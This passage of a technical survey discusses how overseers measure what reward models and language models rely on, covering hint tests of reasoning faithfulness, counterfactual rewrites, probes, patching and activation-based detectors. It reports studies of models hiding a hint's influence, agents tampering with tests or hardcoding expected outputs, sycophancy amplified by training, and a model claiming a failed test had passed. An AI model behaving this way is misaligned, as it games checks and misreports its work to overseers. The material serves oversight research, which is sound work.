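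The post also tested correct hints on questions that a model had first got wrong. All thirty models acknowledged correct hints less often than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap arose because models could reach the correct answer without using the hint, rather than because they concealed its influence. When asked again without any hint, Sonnet 4.5 got about 15% of these questions right, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. When the researchers excluded every question that a model sometimes solved without a hint, the median gap fell to 19 points.

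The hint test counts only questions where the hint points away from the model's usual answer, so it leaves out overdetermined decisions. If a model would have answered A anyway and the hint also points to A, the answer is the same whether or not the hint played a part. An overseer can test whether the model would follow the hint by changing the hint to B, which turns the question into a disagreement input.

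Agents also encounter cues outside the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models contested questions, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of which side the user preferred. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as emails. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to have recorded a decision to do so if the cue came from a tool. The share of all cued answers that matched the preference without such a record was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with tool cues. An answer can match one of two sides by chance, so Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model took no firm side without the cue. This reduces the problem, but a match is still weaker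 evidence that the model relied on the cue than a switch to a hinted option.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning which omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text can't list everything that affected a large network. They tested three small models. When the hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning left the hint out at least 80% of the time. They then sampled more responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses acknowledged it rose to nearly 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b, but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or visual markers. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so the reasoning had contributed to the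 answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

The objection is right about what "unfaithful" means, but it doesn't help an overseer much. If the model's reasoning leaves out the proxy, the overseer gets no warning from it, whether the model omitted the proxy for brevity or for a worse reason. When a model mentions a hint, that is useful evidence that it relied on the hint, but not mentioning it isn't evidence that the model ignored it. Changing the hint and running the model again tests for reliance whether or not the model mentions the hint.

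## Measuring what a reward model responds to in a text

Length, tone and flattery run through a whole answer, so they are harder to change alone than a hint, which can easily be added to a question or removed. In a table, an analyst can overwrite the column for the proxy P without changing the column for the intended cue C. But lengthening an answer means adding particular words, which may contain a new fact, a caveat or a mistake. If the reward then changes, the cause may be the length or something else the edit changed.

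### Naive differences and treatment effects

Let R(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, and let W be 1 if the answer has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest measure compares the average rewards of the two groups:

naive difference = E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plots average reward against answer length for maths problems. This measures the association between length and reward. If harder problems need longer solutions, the plot mixes the reward model's response to length with its response to difficulty.

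The *average treatment effect*, or ATE, compares two versions of the same answer:

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Here Y(1) has the feature, Y(0) lacks it, and the two are otherwise identical. The ATE is a reward model's reliance on the feature, averaged over a set of answers. Averaging over only the answers that already have the feature gives the effect on the treated (ATT), and averaging over only those that lack it gives the effect on the untreated (ATU). The table compares the naive difference with the ATE for P in the running example, where C means "correct" and P means "long".

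| Measure of length | Outputs C | Outputs P | C or P | C and P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive difference | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ATE | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The naive difference is nearly the same for all four models. The ATE distinguishes every pair of models except the last two. The ATT and ATU distinguish those, as the separate effects of removing and adding P did earlier. But computing treatment effects requires each answer both with and without P, and a data set contains only one version.

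### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) use the language model GPT-4o to write the missing version. For example, they tell it to make an answer longer and change nothing else. But GPT-4o also corrects typos and tidies sentences, so comparing the original's reward with the rewrite's means comparing an unpolished text with a polished one.

Their method, RATE, compares two rewrites instead:

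1. Take an answer y that has the feature, and have GPT-4o remove the feature. Call the result y′.
2. Have GPT-4o put the feature back into y′. Call the result y″.
3. Record R(x, y″) − R(x, y′). The original's reward plays no part.
4. For an answer that lacks the feature, add it first and then remove it, and record R(x, y′) − R(x, y″).
5. Average the first group's differences to estimate the ATT and the second group's to estimate the ATU. The average over all answers estimates the ATE.

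GPT-4o has now rewritten both texts in each comparison, so both have its polish. The paper prints a few randomly chosen answers with their rewards, including four short ones from the question-and-answer data set ELI5. Their average reward rose from 0.109 to 0.138 when GPT-4o lengthened them, and fell only to 0.134 when it shortened them again. Comparing the originals with the lengthened versions gives a length effect of 0.029, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 0.004. Four answers are far too few for an estimate, but they show how much of an apparent length effect can come from the rewriting.

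Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. One is that the side changes follow the same distribution whether GPT-4o is adding the feature or removing it. The other is that the reward is a sum of two parts:

R = R₁(prompt, W, features that rewriting never changes) + R₂(prompt, features that rewriting may change)

The expected value of R₂ is then the same for y′ and y″, so it cancels, and only the change in R₁ due to W remains.

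One of the paper's samples shows how the assumption about side changes can fail. The feature was positive sentiment, and the answer listed what a criminal justice degree is able to do for a student. To make it negative, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable", which also made the answer wrong. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the positive version. Only the negative version contains the error, so the error doesn't cancel when the two rewrites are compared, and RATE attributes the whole difference of 0.070 to sentiment.

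The sum fails if the features interact. Suppose a reward model gives extra points for length only when a text has no typos, and all the original answers contain typos. Lengthening those answers would not change their reward. But GPT-4o's rewrites have no typos, so RATE would report the effect of length in typo-free text.

Some features also don't apply to every text. When told to give a negative tone to a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o wrote "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues therefore recommend reading a sample of the rewrites and revising the instructions. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is cheap enough to repeat.

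### Two tests with a known answer

To check an estimate of reliance, researchers need a case where they know the true value. Reber and colleagues used whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. As they increased the share of misspelled words, both the naive difference and the single-rewrite estimate grew more negative, as if an opening vowel lowered the score. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. One review scored −7.6, while its rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite both scored −5.6, so the single-rewrite estimate is −2 and RATE's is 0.

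The second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. It also takes a text and returns a number, which length should hardly affect. They selected about 9,000 film reviews and gradually raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%, so that length became correlated with positive sentiment. The naive difference rose with the correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward as the correlation grew, while RATE's did not.

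The two tests cover the kind of error RATE was designed for, a general clean-up in both directions. They don't show how RATE performs when the side changes depend on the direction, as in the criminal justice example.

### How much length bias remains

For reward models that were among the best in 2024, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the naive difference did, but larger effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artifact of naive measurement. NCSOFT built one of the models to correct several biases of another, including its preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement was smaller than it had seemed, and the correction may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

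Length bias has since changed direction in some models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between a wrong and a correct answer to school maths problems. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words), and the wrong one averaged 184 words. An older model from the OpenAssistant project did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models did worse with padded answers, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. The padded answers are single rewrites, so side effects of the padding could explain part of the gap.

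A large effect isn't necessarily a fault, because people may want the feature too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrites to make pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and asked people to choose between them. Four reward models strongly preferred lists, but so did people, and the models and people disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Lists would still have looked like the biggest problem to an overseer who considered only the size of the effect.

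### Regression on labelled features

An analyst can avoid rewriting altogether and use statistics to separate the features of existing texts. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, took 160,800 pairs of dialogues from Anthropic's data set on helpfulness and harmlessness and had GPT-4 Turbo label each dialogue for 19 features. They then fitted a linear regression to a reward model's scores:

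r = α + Σ β_k × (1 if the text has feature k, otherwise 0) + error

Each prompt has its own constant α, so the regression compares answers to the same prompt. The coefficient β_k, called the feature's *imprint*, is the difference in reward between texts with and without feature k when the prompt and the other labelled features are the same.

The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in a model that had not yet trained on this data set and 2.09 in one that had. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both models scored the same texts with the same labels, so the change must come from the models, although it could still reflect an unlabelled feature that correlates with harmlessness.

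An imprint is a conditional association between a feature and the model's output. Like conditional importance, it holds the other features fixed, but it relates the feature to the reward instead of the correct answer, and it is measured in points of reward instead of accuracy. It equals reliance only if the labels cover everything that affects the reward and is correlated with the feature, and if the effects are additive. In the running example, regressing the output of the model that outputs C on both features gives the right coefficients, 1 for C and 0 for P. If nobody labelled correctness, P would get 0.9, the naive difference. For both "C or P" and "C and P", the regression gives each feature 0.5. These are the correct average effects, but they don't distinguish the two models.

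To handle correlated features, Revel and colleagues follow the standard practice of removing any feature whose *variance inflation factor* is above 5. This factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features explain. If C and P are correlated at 0.9, R² is 0.81 and the factor is 5.3, so the rule would remove at least one of them. If it removed C, P would again get a coefficient of 0.9. Removing either feature makes the remaining coefficients more stable, but it prevents an overseer from comparing C with P, which is the comparison they most need.

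Regression is still useful for screening, because it covers many features at once and needs no new texts. Revel and colleagues also rewrote 1% of the data in a different style. The reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of the original pairs and 71% of the rewritten ones. When the rewriting made the preferred answer less positive in tone, the odds that the model switched to the wrong answer were 1.13 times as high.

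### Training on counterfactual rewrites

Rewritten answers can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the rejected answer from a human comparison, added jargon or padding to it, and trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models already favored flattery less than people did. In these pairs the feature always appears in the rejected answer, so the model learns to penalize it. If the feature is a proxy, the model should learn to ignore it instead.

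Crome, a training method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, uses ties to teach indifference. It assumes that an answer's true quality depends only on certain causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, and that every other feature is irrelevant once these are known. The method has four steps:

1. A language model lists the causal attributes for a question.
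2. It rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The method takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the reward model learns to treat them as a tie, with a 50% probability for each.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and the method keeps those that it gets wrong or is unsure about.

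The tied pairs counteract side effects of the rewriting. An answer that loses a fact usually gets shorter, so the pairs from step 2 could teach the reward model to prefer length. When the same two answers follow an unrelated question, they still differ in length but are labeled a tie, so the longer one gets no extra reward. The developers therefore don't need to list proxies in advance. Any general polish that the rewriting adds is also less of a problem than in a single-rewrite measurement, because the rewritten answer is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others.

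On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome raised average accuracy by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also did better in *best-of-N* selection, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grows, the answers are more likely to include a rare one that exploits a flaw in the reward model, so this is a harder test than accuracy on fixed pairs. Both tests measure performance, so an overseer would have to measure separately, for example with RATE, how much a Crome-trained model still relies on any particular proxy.

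### From reliance to exploitation

Reber and colleagues leave open how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects a language model trained on it. Later work shows that sensitivity alone does not predict the language model's behavior, which also depends on the answers the model already tends to write.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the first step of the change. They consider an idealized form of training in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimization. If a feature appears in a share p of the policy's answers to a prompt, then for small β

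change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the feature − mean reward without it)

The last factor is the naive difference, computed on the policy's own answers to that prompt. A feature can therefore become more common even if the reward model ignores it. Suppose a policy's answers to some prompt have the same proportions as the running example, so that long answers are usually correct. Under the exact formula with β = 1, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 71% if the reward model outputs C, and to 73% if it outputs P.

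On another prompt, half of the policy's long answers and half of its short ones are correct. Under the model that outputs C, the share of correct answers rises to 73% and length doesn't change. Under the model that outputs P, the share of long answers rises to 73% and accuracy doesn't change. So the naive difference on the policy's own answers predicts whether a feature will spread at first, and the treatment effect indicates whether the policy is being rewarded for the feature itself.

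Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy (agreement with a user's false belief). For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then applied best-of-N selection to another language model's answers. As predicted, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average and fell on the others. Under strong optimization, the direction of this change can reverse, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards may then matter more than the average.

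A more direct test is to make the reward depend on a chosen feature by a known amount, then train a policy on that reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a large language model to score answers and added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer that had a chosen feature. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in eight settings with the same bonus. The model exploited the bonus in six settings, starting as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. The table compares the starting step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. The ratio is the odds of the feature among successful answers divided by its odds among unsuccessful ones.

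| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health advice | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

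Within each task, exploitation started sooner when the feature correlated with success in the policy's early answers. This fits the formula, since both the ordinary reward and the bonus reinforce such a feature. The self-praise runs started exploiting late but ended with the lowest scores on both tasks' own benchmarks. Varying the bonus between 0.3 and 1 in some settings did not change the order in which exploitation began.

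Once exploitation began, its growth depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When told to use the fixed format, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format spread much more slowly. In the two settings with no exploitation, Wang and colleagues suspect the feature was too rare for the policy to find in the time available. There are only six cases, all from one small model, but they show that equal reliance can lead to very different outcomes.

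*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) compares the strength of a planted preference in reward models and in the resulting policies. The researchers trained the reward models to favor a marked kind of response when a document contained a trigger. On two data sets, the preference measured 0.48 and 0.53 in the reward models but only about 0.08 and 0.12 in the policies, or 17 to 23% as much. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model should weaken the preference. An auditor who tests only the policy could easily miss a preference this weak, although further training might strengthen it.

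A policy may also not exploit a feature the reward model relies on until something else changes. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model using one of those five reward models, and its stated confidence and accuracy did not change. They repeated the training with a penalty on length. At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. They attribute this to optimization shifting from length to confidence, because hedging takes up words. Some of the accuracy may have been lost because the model had less room to answer. Either way, measuring the reward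 model's reliance on length would have shown only that the penalty was working.

They also prove that this blind spot is general. They construct four starting policies and keep the reward model, the correction and the test data the same. Depending on the starting policy, the correction succeeds, succeeds but increases another bias, shifts the problem to another bias without any gain, or removes something useful. Any score computed from the reward model and the fixed data, including a RATE estimate, is the same in all four cases because it doesn't involve the policy.

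The problem also affects published corrections. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested one that had reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole data set. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones compared during training, the four most recent reward models all favored shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this correlation was stronger than the one before the correction.

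Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two starting policies, using best-of-N selection or a short training run. They also recommend recording changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with accuracy. An overseer can also apply RATE to answers sampled from the current policy and repeat this during training, since the ATT and ATU depend on which answers the policy writes.

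## What a network represents and what it uses

Rewriting an answer tests a reward model from the outside. Someone with access to the network itself can also study its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from the text to the score. An overseer who finds a proxy such as length among these numbers may conclude that the model relies on it. That conclusion could rest on any of three claims:

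- A classifier can decode the proxy from the activations.
- A component that carries the proxy adds to the output.
- Changing the proxy inside the network changes the output.

Only the third claim is about reliance. The first two can be true of a model whose output does not depend on the proxy.

### Probes, linear attribution and patching

A *probe* tests the first claim. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict the proxy from the activations. Its accuracy shows how much information about the proxy is easy to extract from them.

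*Linear attribution* tests the second. Most reward models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has two components, an attention block that moves information between words and an MLP block that processes each word separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final total at the last word. The reward therefore splits into one term per component:

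r = w·h₀ + Σ w·oₖ + b

Here h₀ is the total before the first layer, oₖ is what component k adds, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The term w·oₖ is the attribution of component k. (A final rescaling step, called normalization, complicates this slightly.)

*Patching* tests the third claim. The researcher runs the network on two texts, copies one component's activity from the first run into the second, lets the later layers recompute, and records the change in reward. Copying from a worse answer into a better one tests whether the component is necessary for the higher reward, and copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient. If the two texts differ only in the proxy, any change in reward must come from the proxy.

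| Method | What it shows | Statistical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations carry information about the proxy | Stand-alone importance, with the proxy as the target |
| Linear attribution | A component adds to the output | Scores that divide up one output, such as Shapley values |
| Patching | Changing a component changes the output | Reliance |

The claims can differ even in a very small network. Component A outputs P, component B reads A's output a and outputs C − a, and the network adds the two, so its output is always C. A probe decodes P from A without error, and A's attribution is 1 for every long answer. But patching A from a short answer into a long one lowers a by 1 and raises B's output by 1, so the network's output stays the same. A can also have zero attribution and a large patching effect if the weights w give no weight to its output, but a later component converts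 that output into something they do give weight to.

### Information that a network does not use

A network that reads an answer also takes in its length, so finding length in the activations is unsurprising. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed with synthetic data that probes can recover a property accurately even when the network's task never required that property. In the running example, a probe could also predict P with 95% accuracy from activations that encode only C.

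*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a more direct check, which is to erase the property from the activations and see whether the network does its task worse. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) did this with networks trained on bracket sequences. Probes could read off how deeply the brackets were nested, but erasing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on the networks' behaviour.

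Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe reads with what a model uses. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. A probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 where 0.5 is chance. The team then split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them twice, by how closely they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only on the probe list changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%.

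Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18% of the answers, so the model used that direction, but the probe's near-perfect score did not show how much.

Low probe accuracy doesn't show that a component is unused, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes could read the count only weakly from the parts of the network that represented the objects, yet patching those parts changed the model's answer. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the same parts, but patching them had no effect.

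### Attribution and patching in two reward models

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared attribution with patching in two public reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Each model has 64 components, two in each of its 32 layers. For each of three qualities, Nadaf took one pair of answers and patched every component in turn from the worse answer into the better one. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of a component's attribution and the size of its patching effect. A correlation of 1 means the two methods rank the components in the same order, and −1 means the orders are opposite.

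| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLP blocks had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points of reward, while the first two MLP blocks (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention block (6.09) had the largest patching effects. This contrast between late and early layers did not hold on Skywork's correctness pair, where attention blocks in the middle of the network had the largest patching effects.

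Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy, arguing that other pathways can compensate for a late MLP block but not for a damaged early layer. Compensation can't explain the result for the last MLP block, because no component comes after it. Apart from normalization, patching that block changes the reward by the difference between its contributions to the two answers. The near-zero effect suggests that the block adds about the same amount to both. Alternatively, the patch may have missed the last word, from which the model computes the reward, which could happen if the two answers differ in length.

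The patching evidence is weak because it consists of six pairs from a single author, who warns that each correlation describes one example. Patching all 64 components took about half an hour per pair. The attribution results are better supported because they cover about 695 pairs per model. In both models, the last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of the 200 pairs for each of the three qualities.

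Larger comparisons have used other kinds of network. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) used 100 samples per configuration to study transformers that find formulas to fit data. Attribution consistently picked out many more components than patching showed to be necessary. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested a different shortcut, which estimates patching effects from gradients instead of running each patch. Its rank correlation with real patching was 0.972 in one robot-control model but only 0.251 in another, even with one kind of perturbation excluded. These studies support Nadaf's conclusion that attribution can't replace patching, but they don't show that the two usually rank components in opposite orders.

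*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) prefers attribution to patching for finding the components that resolve contradictions between examples in a prompt. Patching a component that only detects a contradiction can remove the need to resolve it, so patching can flag that component too. This is a false positive in a search for the component that resolves the contradiction, but a correct finding for an overseer, because the output does depend on the detecting component.

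### Redundant pathways

Suppose components A and B both carry P, and the network outputs 1 if either is active. On a long answer, removing either one changes nothing because the other is still active. The output is overdetermined inside the network, just as inputs can overdetermine the output of the "C or P" model. On a short answer, patching in either component's activity from a long answer is enough to produce a 1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealized network that patching any one component can flip a decision that no single removal flips. An overseer who removes components one at a time could therefore conclude that a network ignores P even if its output depends only on P.

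Real networks behave similarly. In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* reported that when researchers removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured compensation in GPT-2, a small language model, on the well-studied task of completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three attention heads (subunits of attention layers) are mainly responsible for writing "Mary". The model's margin in favor of the right name is 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

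Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component as long as the main components are intact. Their method therefore measures each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

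Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and varied the strength λ of the main component's signal from 1 (its normal value) to −1 (its value for the opposite answer). A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, and then respond. Instead, the other components' contributions followed a nearly straight line:

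contribution = own part + γλ

Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope always pushes against the main component, as B does in the network that outputs A + B. Removing the main component also removes this opposition, and the resulting change looks like repair. Seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that the method could test also fit this description. The 81 components aren't a representative sample of their networks, because the team selected them for their connection to words for "true" and "false".

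Small changes to an intact network can reveal a standing counterweight but not a completely dormant backup. In either case, removing a single component can understate its role, so an overseer should also remove components in groups. Changing the proxy in the input text avoids having to choose the right group, because it changes every pathway that carries the proxy.

### Internal states that no text produces

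Patching can create impossible activations, just as shuffling a table can create impossible rows. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network whose natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of the natural state (1, 0) into the natural state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, √2 from the origin. Grant and colleagues prove that, for nearly every shape the natural states could form, patching enough pairs of them must produce a state outside that shape. They also found that three common methods produce such states in practice.

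Some departures are harmless because the later layers ignore them. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on all natural inputs of the relevant kind. In their example, a tiny network assigns an input to class A if the total activity of three units is above zero. Natural members of class A activate either the first unit or the second. The researcher takes an input from class B and adds the average difference between the classes to its internal state. The network now assigns the input to class A, which seems to confirm that the network uses this difference. But for one of the two kinds of B input, the only unit active after this change is the third, which no natural input activates. If the researcher moves the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, the total falls back to zero and the network no longer changes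 its decision.

Nadaf's largest patching effect may partly result from this problem. The two answers in a Skywork helpfulness pair differ in reward by 6.4 points on average, and patching every component would move the reward by exactly the difference between the two answers. Patching the first MLP block alone moved it by 30.31 points. Unless the patched pair had an unusually large difference, the patch pushed the reward far beyond what either answer receives.

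Grant and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that keeps patched states close to natural ones with the same intended content. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced departures from natural states without making the interventions less accurate. The penalty does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. They also recommend testing each patch in several contexts, because a patch that has no visible effect in one context can flip the decision in another.

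This objection limits what patching shows about a network's normal operation. A patch that changes the output proves that the network can respond to the new state, but not that any text would produce it. An overseer can check an important result by changing the proxy in the text itself, because the resulting activations then come from a real input.

### Detecting reward hacking while a model writes code

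Some detectors use activations to catch reward hacking directly. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for coding agents. They had Qwen3-8B work on programming problems for up to three turns, with instructions to make the visible tests pass "by any means necessary". In some runs it could edit the tests, and in others it could cheat only by writing code that recognized the test inputs and printed the expected answers. GPT-5.4 judged most of the 173,561 runs, and a rule labeled the rest honest. A run counted as a shortcut even if the trick failed.

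HackTrace consists of simple classifiers that read the activations the agent already computes while writing its code. Its main measure is the chance that a detector scores a shortcut higher than an honest attempt at the same problem. On problems not used in training, the best classifier that used only activations reached 0.987. Combining several such classifiers with features of the finished files raised this to 0.997 and took about 8 milliseconds per run. The results depended heavily on the choice of labels. When the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained to recognize only successful tricks scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognizing attempted tricks.

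The team also used the score as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. With a strong penalty, that share fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. The weakest penalty barely helped, and 81% of passing solutions were still cheats.

HackTrace is a set of probes that reads activations without changing them, so it can show what accompanies cheating but not what causes it. The activations may simply reflect the code that the agent is writing at that moment, and a classifier that used only 22 features of the finished files scored 0.985. The training experiment doesn't settle the cause either, because it changed the agent's reward rather than the activations. HackTrace is still just as useful for alerting an overseer that an agent is taking a shortcut, but it can't identify which feature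 of the situation led the agent to take it.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) both measured and changed activations. They had language models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none involving cheating, and defined a "going badly" direction as the average difference in activations between the two kinds of story. In Qwen3.6-27B, activity along this direction rose over the ten turns before the model tampered with the tests of an impossible coding task. On one task where the model normally cheated 97% of the time, subtracting the direction reduced cheating to 39%. Subtracting a direction for desperation reduced it only to 64%, and subtracting a random direction had no effect. On another task, adding the "going badly" direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

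This is evidence that the state influences cheating, but the doses were about ten times the natural rise. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural variation along this direction probably accounts for only part of the cheating. Doubling the dose stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that the failed test had passed.

In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the direction predicted cheating poorly because it was just as active when the model failed honestly. Subtracting it still reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%.

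## Looking for a proxy nobody has named

To test whether a model relies on a feature, an overseer must first name the feature. For example, an overseer would lengthen an answer and check whether the reward changes only after suspecting that length matters. If the reward model instead responds to a phrase or a formatting habit that nobody has thought of, none of the overseer's tests will vary that feature. Feature attribution methods such as integrated gradients seem useful here because they score every part of an input without requiring the overseer to name a feature first. For images, the scores form a heat map. If its brightest areas show something irrelevant to the task, the overseer has a candidate proxy.

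### Heat maps and the people who read them

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained an image classifier to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. On pictures of sky or bamboo forest with no animals, the classifier chose the animal paired with that background 97% of the time, so it could classify from the background alone.

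They compared the heat maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marks only the background, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient target, which the team weighted by each method's own map of the empty background. A high score against this target therefore mainly shows that adding an animal changed the map very little.

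In the second part of the study, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at dog pictures, predictions and heat maps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With the three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for the one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected a model trained on mislabeled data more firmly (medians of 1, 2 and 1), mainly because of its predictions, not its heat maps.

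*Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the harder case in which the user doesn't know what to look for. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a background blur to one class of training images, which were hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that lacked it and counted how many of the model's predictions switched to the matching class. A model counted as relying on the signal if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for each of the signals. The researchers could run this test of reliance only because they knew the signal.

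The table shows how closely the heat maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. The ranges cover four attribution methods.

| Images | Model relies on the tag | Model does not rely on the tag |
|---|---|---|
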